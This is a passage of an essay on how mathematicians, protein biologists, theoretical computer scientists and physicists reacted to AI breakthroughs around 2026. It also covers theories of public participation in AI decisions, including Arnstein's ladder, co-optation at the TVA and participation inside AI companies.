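Events since then support Tao's argument about trust. The Lean community certified the enormous Riemann proof in a day, though no human had read it. A computer that can verify work on that scale can also verify a stranger's contribution to a group project.

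The argument that research needs more people looks weaker. In 2023, it took more than 20 people to put a known proof into Lean. Three years later, four people using AI put a proof of the Poincaré conjecture into Lean, which was a much bigger job. These are only two examples, and some teams may have had more help than the lists of names suggest, but AI seems to be taking over the small, separate steps that made it easy for outsiders to join in. It also seems to be taking over neglected problems, where amateurs have less to offer when a company can try thousands of these problems at once.

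DeepTech reports that a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

There is still work for groups to do. DeepTech reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere quickly began writing a version of the Riemann proof that people can follow. Participants in Harvard CMSA's October summit wanted mathematicians to set up large collaborations with shared resources and to credit people for taking part. But explaining a proof in number theory takes more expertise than checking one small step, so amateurs would find it harder to help. Many young mathematicians also did not want this kind of work as their main job.

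Nobody seems to have measured whether joining one of these projects changes people's opinion of AI. The volunteers probably liked the idea of machine-assisted mathematics to begin with. Tao's example shows that involvement doesn't always prevent criticism. Few mathematicians had used AI more, or had more influence over how others used it, yet he signed the medallists' declaration in September. His experience with AI may have helped him see what the companies could have done differently.

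Wider participation could also please one group while harming another. An amateur who proves a theorem with AI can do mathematics that was previously out of reach, but is one more competitor for a doctoral student who has spent five years learning to do the same thing. One respondent to the MIT survey complained that people with almost no understanding of a field could now produce the same results as someone who had studied it.

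## How have other research communities reacted?

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins saw an AI company solve a problem they had worked on for decades in 2018 and 2020, before mathematicians had the same experience. The biologists made no declaration like the Fields medallists', but they did protest in 2024, when the same company restricted access to a later system.

### A contest that the field ran itself

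A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so a reliable way to predict it would save a lot of work.

In 1994, researchers led by John Moult started the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest to find out who could best predict the shapes of proteins. Every two years, laboratories that have measured a protein's shape, or are about to, keep the result secret and give the organisers only the order of its amino acids. Teams submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes, without knowing who made each one.

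To calculate the main score, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one. They work out what share of the amino acids is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and average the four shares. If the shares are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the prediction scores 75 out of 100. Above 90, the differences between the two shapes are about as small as the errors in the laboratory measurements.

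DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, entered the contest in 2018 under the group name A7D. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, describes its system, AlphaFold, which used neural networks to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids. AlphaFold came first, well ahead of Yang Zhang's academic group in the category for proteins with new kinds of shape. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins, according to *DeepMind and CASP14*, an article in the IUCr's newsletter for crystallographers.

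Many researchers were shaken. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had competed in the 2018 contest, called the result "a serious indictment of academic science" in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, because dozens of university groups had lost to DeepMind, a newcomer. He subtitled his post on the 2020 contest, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, "It feels like one's child has left home", which suggests pride as well as loss.

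Players of Foldit, an online game about folding proteins, were amateurs with less to lose, though they had entered the CASP contest in 2012 and 2014. In 2018, a player called Susume shared the news of DeepMind's win in a forum thread, *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*, and another player called it exciting. Foldit's own post, *AlphaFold*, called the result an "incredible achievement" but said that the problem was far from solved.

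### What open access did

After the 2020 contest, researchers worried about access to AlphaFold 2. Protein researchers at Oxford wrote on their blog, Blopig, that it was astoundingly good, but warned that its details might stay unpublished for more than a year, as the first version's had.

DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code in July 2021, about eight months after the protein-prediction contest. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had used what DeepMind had disclosed to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold, so secrecy was already losing its commercial value. DeepMind and a European research institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein shapes, which grew to more than 200 million within a year. DeepMind at first barred commercial use of the trained model but lifted that restriction in January 2022.

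By the 2022 contest, the most successful teams had built AlphaFold into their own methods. "Everyone is using AlphaFold", says Zhang, whose group it had beaten four years earlier, in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. AlQuraishi adds in the same article that the easy problems are gone and some of the next ones will be harder. Specialists had lost their old problem, but they could use AlphaFold for free to work on new ones.

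When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it did not release the code. Researchers could use a website that limited daily predictions and excluded many possible drugs, while DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, used the system to develop medicines. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter objecting that they could not test or build on the work. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months and did so that November, though only for non-commercial use.

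This is close to a natural experiment, because the company, the field and the kind of tool were the same. Biologists adopted the version they could use freely and protested against the restricted one. But access was not the only difference. The signatories also accused Nature of breaking its own rules on sharing code, so some of their anger was about unequal treatment, and DeepMind had also become a commercial competitor to some of them.

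### What mathematics lacked

Protein researchers chose to enter a contest with a published timetable, and its 2018 result gave them two years' warning before AlphaFold 2. Mathematicians, by contrast, received 722 manuscripts in one day, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to enter their open problems in a competition.

The two fields also differ in who uses the answers. A biologist studying malaria wants a protein's shape for use in other work, and doesn't mind how a computer found it. AlQuraishi put the number of academic specialists in predicting shapes in the low hundreds. Far more biologists could use the results. Mathematicians are the main users of most new theorems, and many of them value finding a proof as well as having one.

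Mathematics had a trusted way to check results, but this was not enough to prevent a backlash. The software Lean can check a proof more strictly than assessors can check a protein's shape, because laboratory measurements contain errors.

Nobody seems to have surveyed protein specialists before and after AlphaFold, which leaves a large gap in the comparison. The best-known accounts come from people who stayed in the field and did well, so they are unlikely to include, for example, a student who gave up in 2021.

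### Theoretical computer scientists and a false hypothesis

OpenAI's October 6 release also affected theoretical computer scientists, whose work is proving theorems about which problems computers can solve efficiently. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In text messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called part of the proof "alien craziness" and said she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

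On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* on-off switches can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

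The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Its ratio to *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent falls below *cn* for large enough puzzles, whatever the value of *c*. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, while the observable universe has only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Theorists lost an assumption behind many of their results, but no existing software became faster or obsolete.

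Researchers quickly began checking and simplifying the proof. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow recommended a simpler version by Ryan O'Donnell in a Computational Complexity blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Shiva Kintali had posted another. OpenAI arranged for the proof to be verified and studied by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a still simpler proof.

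Theorists could improve this result within days, which gave them something to contribute. That may have made it easier to accept than the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz could barely read. The result also came three weeks after that proof, when theorists had already had their biggest shock.

### When the researchers use the AI themselves

Some theorists have used AI to make the breakthroughs. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total length or cost. An engineer could use one to connect towns with as little cable as possible. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either used random choices or took slightly longer, and finding one this fast without random choices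 had been an open problem for decades.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three authors as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They had used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then checked, simplified and clarified its work. This is roughly what the Advisory Group had recommended. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper that discloses help from AI, had cited theirs before the end of November.

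Aaronson admired the result but called the period a "terrifying rollercoaster". He was angriest with people who deny that AI can solve such problems. Distress is a poor measure of backlash, because a researcher can be frightened of AI without opposing the companies that make it.

### A conference rewrites its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, responded with rules rather than a protest. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The 99-member programme committee debated what to do and voted for experimental policies for the 2027 conference.

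| Rule | What it is for | A possible drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most five papers per author | Limiting the number of submissions | Students of a prolific supervisor may miss out |
| Named authors and public submissions | Making authors stand behind finished work | Some may hold back early results for fear that others will extend them |
| A video of 20–30 minutes by an author | Showing that somebody understands the paper | Reviewers may mark down people who are not native English speakers |
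| AI allowed, with disclosure of substantial use | Letting authors and reviewers benefit from it | It is unclear what reviewers should do with the information |

The first three drawbacks come from Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), and the last comes from Gasarch's *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026). Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor video talk alone, and AI may help with the slides but not give the presentation.

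The rules did not keep submissions at their old level. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list showed 1,665 in November. There might have been more without the rules, and authors who failed to send a video would drop out.

These rules apply to competitors as well, which is the kind of protection one reluctant AI user in the MIT survey wanted. They also give researchers a real say, but only over their own conference, since OpenAI and Anthropic can release what they like without submitting it to STOC.

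Hiring is harder to change because each university makes its own decisions. A group of theory faculty has asked departments to consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) supports the idea and wonders why it took AI to make the field put quality first. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts notes that many European institutions already judge applicants on three papers. If every department did so, applicants would gain nothing from using AI to generate a fourth paper.

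Many junior theorists are still anxious. Huiberts describes them wondering whether to join the rush to publish machine-made proofs, and fearing that somebody else will publish first. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) calls the situation a crisis and tells senior academics that they owe younger colleagues a plan instead of despair. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage of jobs to university finances and falling enrolment as well as AI, and expects the strongest candidates to find good posts while others struggle.

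### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. When OpenAI had a proof in October, it approached a committee of five experts chaired by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem that the proof concerns.

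The committee decided to check the material before releasing it, which angered mathematicians who wanted to see the proof. Lausson (2026) reported on November 5, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week but would withhold the 1,147-page written proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part of the proof was still missing when the Lean version came out. On November 25 the committee released everything it had.

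The committee's statement that day, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), makes a good case for outside experts. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to decide whether the theorem it proves is the one the company announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee thought the weak theorem and the missing credit to earlier human work were both good reasons to check such material before releasing it.

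But the committee accepted that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set it. It wanted physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably through a professional society. A small panel can improve a release and still leave everyone else without a say. OpenAI had given five people a say, and researchers outside the group became angry with those five as well as with the company.

### Physicists who wrote the exam

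To test AI, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected problems that researchers had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. The best models solved about 60% of the problems in September, and GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% by the time the set was complete.

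It eventually got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). It also found mistakes in several of the physicists' own answers. Raju felt shock, excitement and fear, slept badly for several nights, and has paused taking on doctoral students. As in the protein contest, the field's own researchers designed and judged the test, but the result still frightened Raju, who ran it.

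Reactions seem to vary with age and rank. A second Chinese article, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), describes leading physicists as surprisingly calm and younger ones as unable to sleep. Students traditionally develop their judgement by doing long calculations, which AI can now do for them. Senior physicists already have that judgement and can turn to questions such as quantum gravity, where AI can produce consistent theories but nobody has an experiment to choose between them.

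Physicists also use AI tools heavily, for example to reproduce results and check old papers. Submissions in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, and researchers became more guarded with one another, as some young mathematicians had. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, sees potential for both help and harm from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

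### Surveys across the sciences

Large surveys suggest that scientists are using AI more and have also become more concerned about it. The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in 2025 for its *ExplanAItions* study and compared the answers with those from a year earlier.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI tools | 57% | 84% |
| Worry about inaccurate or invented answers | 51% | 64% |
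| Worry about privacy and security | 47% | 58% |

In Wiley's 2025 survey of researchers, 85% said AI had made them more efficient. But the share of listed tasks at which researchers thought AI already outperformed people fell from more than half in 2024 to less than a third in 2025. Researchers may have learned AI's faults by using it, as Bauer's theory of resistance would predict. The mix of users may also have changed, since Wiley did not follow the same people from year to year.

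Another publisher, Elsevier, surveyed more than 3,000 researchers in 2025 and found that 58% used AI for work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 32% thought their institution governed AI well, and 27% felt they had enough training. Its figure for AI use is much lower than Wiley's, probably because the questions and samples differed, but both rose steeply.

People can worry about invented answers without opposing AI, and those who rely on a tool every day have more reason to care about its mistakes. Both surveys also predate the breakthroughs of autumn 2026. A biologist who complained in 2025 that a chatbot made up references might now worry more about chatbots that are accurate.

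### What separates the calmer cases from the angrier ones

The cases suggest that each community's reaction may have depended on who set the problem, who judged the answer, who could use the tool and whose job was at risk.

| Case | Who set the problem | Who judged the answer | Who could use the tool | Whose work was at risk | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020–21 | The field's own contest | Independent assessors | Almost everyone, after eight months | A few hundred specialists | Shock, then wide adoption |
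| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | DeepMind | A journal's reviewers | Researchers, with tight limits | Specialists and rival developers | An open letter |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | AI companies | Lean and leading theorists | The companies | Mainly junior theorists | Simpler proofs within days |
| Yang–Mills, 2026 | OpenAI | Lean and five experts | OpenAI | A small group of specialists | Anger about secrecy and credit |
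| Physics test, 2026 | Physicists | Physicists | Paying users | Mainly students | Alarm, but little protest |
| Mathematics, September and October 2026 | OpenAI | Lean and mathematicians | OpenAI | Mainly early-career mathematicians | Open letters and calls to stop cooperating |

Researchers may react more calmly when their own field sets the problem, because they have agreed to the test and know when to expect the result. The protein contest and the physics test both fit this pattern. But companies chose to attack the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and theorists still responded mostly by improving the proof.

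A trusted judge seems to settle little beyond whether a result is correct. Nobody had to argue for long about whether the Yang–Mills proof was valid, so the dispute moved on to credit and access.

Access has the best evidence behind it, from the contrast between the two versions of AlphaFold. It may matter most when researchers want the tool as a means to another goal. It would help young mathematicians less, because they would still be competing with colleagues who had the same model.

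The risk to jobs best explains who is distressed, since junior researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science seem more anxious than senior ones. But Fields medallists with secure posts led the September declaration, while many of the students with the most to lose were paying for AI subscriptions, so job risk doesn't explain who protests. Junior researchers may keep quiet because they need jobs and references, or because they depend on the tools.

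Six cases are far too few to distinguish between four explanations, especially when several conditions changed together. The reactions also came mostly from people with blogs or reputations. The cases from late 2026 influenced one another, because a physicist who read about the mathematicians in October had time to prepare for the same thing.

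## Is less backlash the right aim of participation?

In 2024, DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 3 after hundreds of scientists protested. If it had instead satisfied fifty of them with an advisory meeting and kept the code private, there would have been less backlash, but most biologists would have been worse off.

### Opposition as a cost

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) argues for participation as a way to win consent. The institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, surveyed 3,727 British adults with the pollster Ipsos. It found that 39% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Lack of trust in what AI produces was the most common barrier to using it, named by 38%. The institute fears that distrust will keep people from using systems that would help them and push politicians into needlessly strict laws.

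In the institute's account of older technologies, public opposition harmed people who had never protested. Public distrust has kept the market for genetically modified crops small in many countries, although the crops could help reduce malnutrition. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the institute blames that decision for higher electricity prices and greater use of fossil fuels.

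The institute argues that the government cannot build "justified trust" through marketing, because people need good reason to believe that a system is competent and that the intentions behind it are good. It says officials should choose uses of AI that people care about, such as quicker medical appointments, and test them in real conditions. Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action*, also warn that distrust will undermine the government's plans for growth unless the government includes the public in AI development.

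In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Hetan Shah (2026), who runs the British Academy, describes Care.data, a British project to link family doctors' records with hospital data. Its backers thought it so obviously good that they pushed ahead without engaging the public, and it collapsed. Shah concedes that listening to the public may seem to slow innovation in the short run, but calls skipping it "a false economy".

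A rough calculation shows when Shah would be right. Suppose consulting the public takes a year, and a project that skips it may collapse and lose five years. The expected delay from skipping it is five years multiplied by the chance of collapse, so consulting saves time on average if that chance is above one in five. This assumes that consultation would prevent the collapse and that the technology is certainly worth having, so that only delay matters.

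### Opposition as a correction

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, doesn't accept that assumption. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* came out in August 2026. She uses "artificial state" to mean one in which corporations take over the work of democratic government without the consent of the governed. She called it "government by machine instead of government by consent" in a radio interview, NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026).

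Lepore argues that private companies now own the places where much public debate happens, and that some of their leaders see themselves as above any government. Citizens, she argues, therefore have to insist that they make the decisions rather than the people who own the machines. She sees this happening in the fight over data centres. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says that voters of all parties have been removing officials who approved the buildings, and calls the dispute "a real democratic deliberation". Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* adds that her book ends with a growing backlash, including New York's pause on data centres. If Lepore is right, calming the backlash would remove one of the few ways the public can change course.

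"I'm not a Luddite", she says in Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026), where she defends the machines that count the census and help pay benefits. In the same interview she complains that companies borrow the language of democracy, as when Facebook set up a "supreme court" for deleted posts and Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for Claude. A company forum that calls itself democratic but has no power would be open to the same complaint.

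Dutch opponents of a system called SyRI corrected a technology in this way. SyRI combined government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and in 2020 a court ruled against the system. If officials had placated the opponents with a listening exercise, the system might have kept running. The Tony Blair Institute also cites SyRI as a warning about lost trust, but it mistakenly blames SyRI for about 26,000 wrongful accusations from a separate scandal over childcare benefits.

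Lepore overstates how much of the public is on her side. She told NSPR that more than 70% of Americans oppose data centres and don't think AI will bring anything good to their lives. In October, Americans split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them. She also says that democratic deliberation has to happen in person, whereas a campaign to remove a councillor can succeed without the two sides meeting.

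Opponents can also be wrong, and some people gain from keeping them angry. In The New Republic's *Transcript*, a June 2026 interview, the writer Astra Taylor calls opposition to data centres a huge opportunity for the Democratic Party. A party that wins votes from a backlash has a reason to prolong it, just as a company facing one has a reason to end it. The damage from a mistaken refusal depends partly on how easy it is to reverse. New York's pause lasts a year at most, whereas a demolished nuclear power station cannot be restarted.

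Lepore and the institute agree that advertising is no substitute for a public role, but they disagree about what should happen when well-informed people still say no. None of the institute's five main recommendations would let the public reject a system. Lepore would let citizens refuse, but she would then have to justify that refusal to a patient in another town who would have benefited from the system.

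### Arnstein's ladder

Americans had a similar argument in the 1960s, when federal programmes to rebuild poor neighbourhoods promised residents a part in the planning. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for one of them, Model Cities. Her *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) defined participation as power and sorted its forms into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The right-hand column below applies the rungs to a school district buying an AI tutor.

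| Rung | What citizens get | The AI tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8. Citizen control | Full managerial power | Parents and teachers run the tutor themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats where decisions are made | They hold six of the nine seats on the buying committee |
| 6. Partnership | The power to negotiate | The district cannot sign without the parents' association |
| 5. Placation | A chance to advise, while officials decide | Two chosen parents sit on the committee of nine |
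| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | The district surveys parents, then does as it likes |
| 3. Informing | Information, with no way to reply | Parents get a leaflet |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed faults | Teachers who report wrong marks must take a course in "AI confidence" |
| 1. Manipulation | A chance to lend their names | A parents' council endorses a tutor the district has already bought |

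Arnstein called the two lowest rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. One of the two lowest rungs is therapy, which she illustrated with the case of a Pennsylvania father who took his sick baby to a hospital. A young doctor sent them home, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to classes on child care.

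As an example of consultation, she described a meeting of 300 mostly hostile residents in New Haven, Connecticut. Officials asked for a show of hands on each part of a plan, such as a health clinic, and called this participation in planning. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

The Tony Blair Institute proposes public lectures on AI and a scheme for visiting institutions that use it. Both are on the informing rung. The institute's proposed national AI centre could be higher because it would also involve the public in developing the technology, but how high would depend on who made the decisions.

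Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, comes close to the top. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading aloud, and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system and has refused to give them to large technology companies.

The ladder measures how much power participants have, not whether their decisions are good or fair. Six parents with a majority could drop a tutor that helps dyslexic children in other families. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, that in reality there might be 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless were a single bloc.

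### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

Powerful outsiders can also change the organisation that invites them in. The US government founded the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Its leaders were proud of working through local "grass roots" institutions. The sociologist Philip Selznick, who studied the agency in the early 1940s, was more critical. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he described co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

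In formal co-optation, one of two kinds Selznick distinguished, an organisation shares responsibility without sharing much power. For example, local farmers' associations helped run the TVA's fertiliser trials. This made the programme look like their own, but they had little say in its policy.

Informal co-optation gives real power to outsiders who are strong enough to do damage. The TVA left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation spoke mainly for better-off farmers and had friends in Congress. The TVA got political protection in return. But its agricultural staff then sided with these allies against federal agencies that helped poor tenants, and the TVA gave up a policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

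Loterre's *cooptation* uses a definition from an encyclopedia of governance, which says that bringing in opponents may be merely symbolic or may divert the organisation from its original goals. An AI company might practise formal co-optation by publishing a report on a forum of 1,000 citizens, and quietly change a policy because its largest customer objected.

Later historians have questioned Selznick's account. *Power Plays* (SUNY Press) gives more weight to political conflict, networks and ruthless domination in the TVA's early years. If that is right, the farm interests may have fought their way in, and the TVA had less choice about co-opting them than Selznick's book suggests.

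### Participation inside AI companies

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied how AI companies used public participation in practice. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts. They found that participation gave members of the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

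Most interviewees thought participation was good, but it was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and few staff had the training. Companies usually consulted specialists instead of ordinary people. One interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described colleagues who talked to some Black people, heard that a product was fine, and took this as proof that it was fair.

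General-purpose AI made public participation harder still. People can easily discuss a particular product, but one company got little from asking the public about AI models in general. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, partly because competitors might use it. Public anger didn't put much pressure on them either, according to the interviewee at the large company, who said five years of bad headlines "didn't affect share price, or revenue".

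Twelve interviews are too few to represent an industry. The researchers invited 47 people directly, and many of those who agreed already cared about the subject. Their interest probably makes the finding stronger, because even they could seldom describe a project of their own. But the study is now dated. ChatGPT came out halfway through the interviews, and AI companies have since paid for large public forums and published the results.

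There is some evidence that later public input changed the rules for AI models. Anthropic added one principle from its 2023 public input exercise to the rules for Claude 3, and OpenAI revised some of its rules after a survey in 2025. A new rule may not change a product much, because the model may already behave as the rule requires or may fail to follow it. To find out, researchers would have to give the model the same requests before and after the change. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or traced a recommendation from one of Meta's forums to a feature that users can see.

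### Unpaid work that lends legitimacy

A company can benefit from participation even if it ignores everything people say. Groves and colleagues cite Mona Sloane and co-authors, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Millions of people have worked for AI developers without noticing, for example by picking out traffic lights in pictures to prove they were human. Sloane and her co-authors warn of "participation washing", in which a company claims to value disadvantaged people's knowledge but uses them as unrecognised labour.

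A woman Arnstein quotes had made the same complaint. She said officials kept surveying her neighbourhood and nothing ever came of it, and that while the interviewer earned $3 an hour, "my washing doesn't get done that day".

Abeba Birhane and co-authors studied cases in which communities helped to build AI, including work on African languages and Māori. They sort participation by whether it aims to improve an algorithm, improve the process of making it, or let people explore a question together. They think such projects can advance justice, but acknowledge that participants may end up with a product that harms them. For example, a better speech-recognition system could make it easier to monitor the people who recorded their voices for it.

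Paying participants would address the complaint about labour but not the one about legitimacy. A company could pay each member of a panel $500, ignore the panel's advice and still advertise its commitment to listening. Payment may make members less willing to criticise the company, which is one reason to have an independent body handle the payments.

### Whether a weak say can grow

Some people would accept a weak say in the hope of getting a stronger one. Arnstein thought that informing and consulting people could be legitimate first steps. In Denver, residents changed a plan even though they were only giving their opinions. Planners had assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in spending. Residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions.

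The process was more contentious in New Haven, where the meeting with the show of hands, on top of many earlier shams, made residents so suspicious that they demanded control of the whole programme. Participation led to a stronger demand for power because it had failed to calm people down.

People can also lose some of the say they have been given. Earlier anti-poverty programmes had promised "maximum feasible participation" by the poor, and in a few cities residents gained real power. Officials in Washington then designed the Model Cities programme to give elected city councils the final veto. Their argument was reasonable, since voters had chosen the councils, but most residents were back at placation or below on Arnstein's ladder, able at most to advise.

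Another reply to the critics is that refusing to take part leaves the decision to somebody else. Martin Hairer made a version of this argument when he joined the mathematicians' Advisory Group. It is most convincing when the company can easily manage without the person who refuses. Hollywood's writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, so they could reject an annual meeting about technology and strike for binding limits on AI instead. A volunteer who walks out of a weekend forum lacks that leverage because the organisers can invite someone else.

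### Telling influence from display

Suppose that opposition to a data centre falls from 60% to 40% in each of two towns after public meetings. In the first town, the company moved its generators away from the school, while in the second it made the meetings more pleasant but changed nothing about the project. A researcher who measured only backlash would rate the meetings in both towns as equally successful. If Bauer is right that resistance works like pain, the second town's meetings reduced the warning of a problem without fixing the problem.

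Three questions would distinguish the two towns: whether the decision could still change when people spoke, whether it did change because of them, and whether they could refuse. Daly suggests rules that would help answer these questions. Before a school board or public agency signs an AI contract, it should explain in plain language what data the system needs, who can use the data and who can suspend the system. It should then give people time to question the terms, and say which of their concerns changed the final agreement.

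An organiser could make the second question easier to answer by giving an outsider a draft of the decision before consulting anyone, then publishing how the final decision differs. A company can abuse this by putting an outrageous clause in the draft just to remove it later. A stricter test would be to brief two separate panels and see whether the decision follows their advice when they disagree with the company.

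Who chooses the options also matters. Arnstein reports that poor mothers repeatedly said in surveys that they wanted small playgrounds, without having been told that free health insurance was possible. A forum on how AI glasses should record people may likewise find strong support for a warning light if "don't sell them" is not an option.

| Case | Could the decision change? | Did it? | Could participants refuse? |
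| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's public forums | Yes, if Meta chose | No published example of a changed feature | They could leave, but not stop a product |
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | Yes, if Anthropic chose | One principle added | They could leave, but not stop the model |
| The mathematicians' Advisory Group | How OpenAI released results, but not whether it produced them | More documentation | They could criticise in public; OpenAI declined to stop |
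| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Yes | Binding limits on AI | Yes, together by striking and individually under the contract |

By these tests, only the writers had firm power. The first three groups had some influence, or at least a chance of it, so it would be unfair to call their work mere display. A mini-public that changes one rule has done more than a committee that signs a letter of support. But none of these three groups could have made the company accept a refusal.

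Passing all three tests would not guarantee less backlash. People who can refuse a project sometimes will, so a company that gives them this power has to be ready to lose the project.
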